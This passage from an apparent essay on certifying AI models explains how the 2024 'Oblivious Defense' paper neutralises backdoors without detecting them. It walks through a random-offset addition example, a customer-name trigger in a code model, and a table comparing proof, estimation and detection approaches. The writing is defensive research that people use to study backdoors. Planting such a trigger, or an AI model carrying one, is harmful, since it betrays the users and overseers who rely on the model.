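*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes protect against a backdoor without detecting it. The paper came two years after the theorem on undetectable backdoors, and two of the theorem's four authors worked on it. It compares its approach to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

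A simple example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed size, so the inputs to each addition look random whatever x and y are. If errors on the three additions are independent, the final answer is wrong at most about 39% of the time. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. After 101 repetitions, the chance of a wrong answer is about 1%, even if the program always fails when asked to add x and y directly.

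The same idea works on backdoors because the model is never run on the suspicious input itself. Randomized smoothing, an older defence, runs the model on many inputs close to the original, but an attacker can corrupt that whole neighbourhood. Goldwasser and colleagues instead use inputs that each look like a typical random one, on which an accurate model is usually right.

They prove that this removes backdoors when the correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial, and for a broader class that includes shallow decision trees. Some versions clean one answer at a time, and others produce a whole clean model. The cleaned answers are accurate on average and essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor. None of the versions uses the model's weights. The guarantee depends on an assumption about the task, and it holds however maliciously the supplier built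 the model.

Writing software is nothing like a linear function, but the firm could use a related trick. If the right program doesn't depend on which customer asked for it, the firm can run each request three times, each time replacing the customer's name with one chosen at random from its 40,000 customers, and keep a program that at least two runs agree on. A backdoor triggered by Tarn's name would then almost never affect the result, even if nobody knew that Tarn was the target, but one triggered by the date still could. The firm has to find something that the right answer doesn't depend on, and for most language model tasks, nobody has identified anything as useful as the structure of addition. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models.

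Their result rules out the claim that certification always requires detection or enumeration. It leaves open whether methods that avoid both will ever work on large models, and so far the proofs and estimates about a model's own mechanisms have come from understanding those mechanisms. For a property like deception, the table's proof and estimation methods would also need a detector to define what they are ruling out.

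| Basis | What it needs | Largest system covered in this work | Lower goal it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about a region of inputs | An exact property and a specified region | Vision models | None |
| Compact proof of average accuracy | An exact property, an account of the mechanism and a worst-case bound on the rest | One-layer transformers with about 8,300 weights | Enumeration of mechanisms |
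| Estimation by searching for triggers | An exact property, a distribution of inputs and a successful search | Four-layer transformer, one token of output | Detection |
| Estimation by extrapolating activations | An exact property and a fitted distribution that holds for rare cases | Four-layer transformer, one token of output | None |
| Estimation from the weights | An account of all the structure that training added | About 330,000 weights if untrained, 32 if trained | Enumeration, in a form that programs can read |
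| Removal without detection | Known structure in the correct answers | Proofs for simple classes of functions | None |
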